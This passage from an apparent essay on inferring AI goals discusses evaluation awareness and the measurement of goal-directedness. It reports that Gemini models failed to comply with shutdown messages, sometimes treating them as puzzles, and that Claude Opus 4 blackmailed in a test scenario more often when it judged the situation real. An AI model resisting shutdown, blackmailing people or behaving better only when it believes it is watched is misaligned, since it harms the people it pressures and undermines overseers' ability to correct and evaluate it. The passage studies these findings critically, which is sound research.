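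Dennett's intentional stance connects beliefs, desires and actions, and an investigator who knows two of these can often work out the third. People who study animals can usually assume that the animal wants food, safety or a mate. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model. In a simple conversation, they also have no separate action to compare with the model's words. If a man says he trusts a bridge but walks a mile to avoid it, we judge his belief by the detour. If a model that only writes text contradicts itself, we may not be able to tell which statement it would act on. Agents that send emails or edit files are easier to judge in this respect.

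A model may also recognise the scene as a test. Newer and larger Gemini models rated most scenes from the honesty test as implausible, and when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such instructions, it often named a researcher in AI safety. The question may have prompted that suspicion, but models also raise it unprompted. In the shutdown experiment, Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The share was 89 per cent when the instructions had warned about a shutdown in advance. A model that takes the message for a puzzle has a good reason to look for a way round it, even if it has no aim to survive.

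In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the suspicion of being tested seemed to have the opposite effect. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This fits the idea that it behaved better when it thought it was being tested. But the model reached its own conclusion in each run, so whatever led it to conclude that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

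A model's suspicion that it is being tested can explain both more resistance and less blackmail, so an investigator could use it to rescue almost any failed prediction. Latsis raised this objection against the subjective version of situational logic. The model's written reasoning is some independent evidence that it had the suspicion. However, such reasoning does not always show accurately what produced the action, and a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down.

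Järviniemi and colleagues also found that several of the factors they varied to study misbehaviour changed how often the three Claude 4.5 models mentioned being in a test. Saying that someone would review the model's actions, for example, affected this rate about as much as a conflict of goals did. A researcher who adds a supervisor to the scenario may therefore change both the risk of getting caught and the chance that the model takes the scenario for an experiment.

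### Whether goals can be measured at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better experiments can solve these problems. They mainly criticise a proposal by Matt MacDermott and colleagues in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible. In the usual example, this assumption predicts a mouse's path through a maze if the mouse heads straight for the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

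Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. No route is now better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that is desperate for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every possible behaviour a score of zero in this case, so it does not distinguish the two mice. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which compares what an agent does with what it is able to do, might handle such cases.

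Rajcic and Søgaard think it is much harder to say which goal the mouse has. It may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each added detail makes a different goal. If there are two mice and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be asking the same about it. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and is not an objective property of the system.

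They are right that the score depends on which goals an experimenter thinks of. Nobody can test every possible goal, and Google DeepMind's researchers could separate "finish the problems" from "stay switched on" only because they had thought of both. But once someone has stated two goals, the observer does not decide which one predicts behaviour better. If the mouse ignores a new piece of cheese in another corner, it was not after just any cheese. An investigator does not need to choose between two descriptions of a goal if they predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters to her.

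Everitt and colleagues' results also suggest that the measure reflects more than the observer's point of view. The researchers chose the goals and how to divide up the tasks, but they did not choose how the models ranked, and the ranking was roughly the same in all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it was also similar when they counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. All of these tasks involved stacking or measuring blocks, though, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas before anyone relies on the measure to predict what a model will do.
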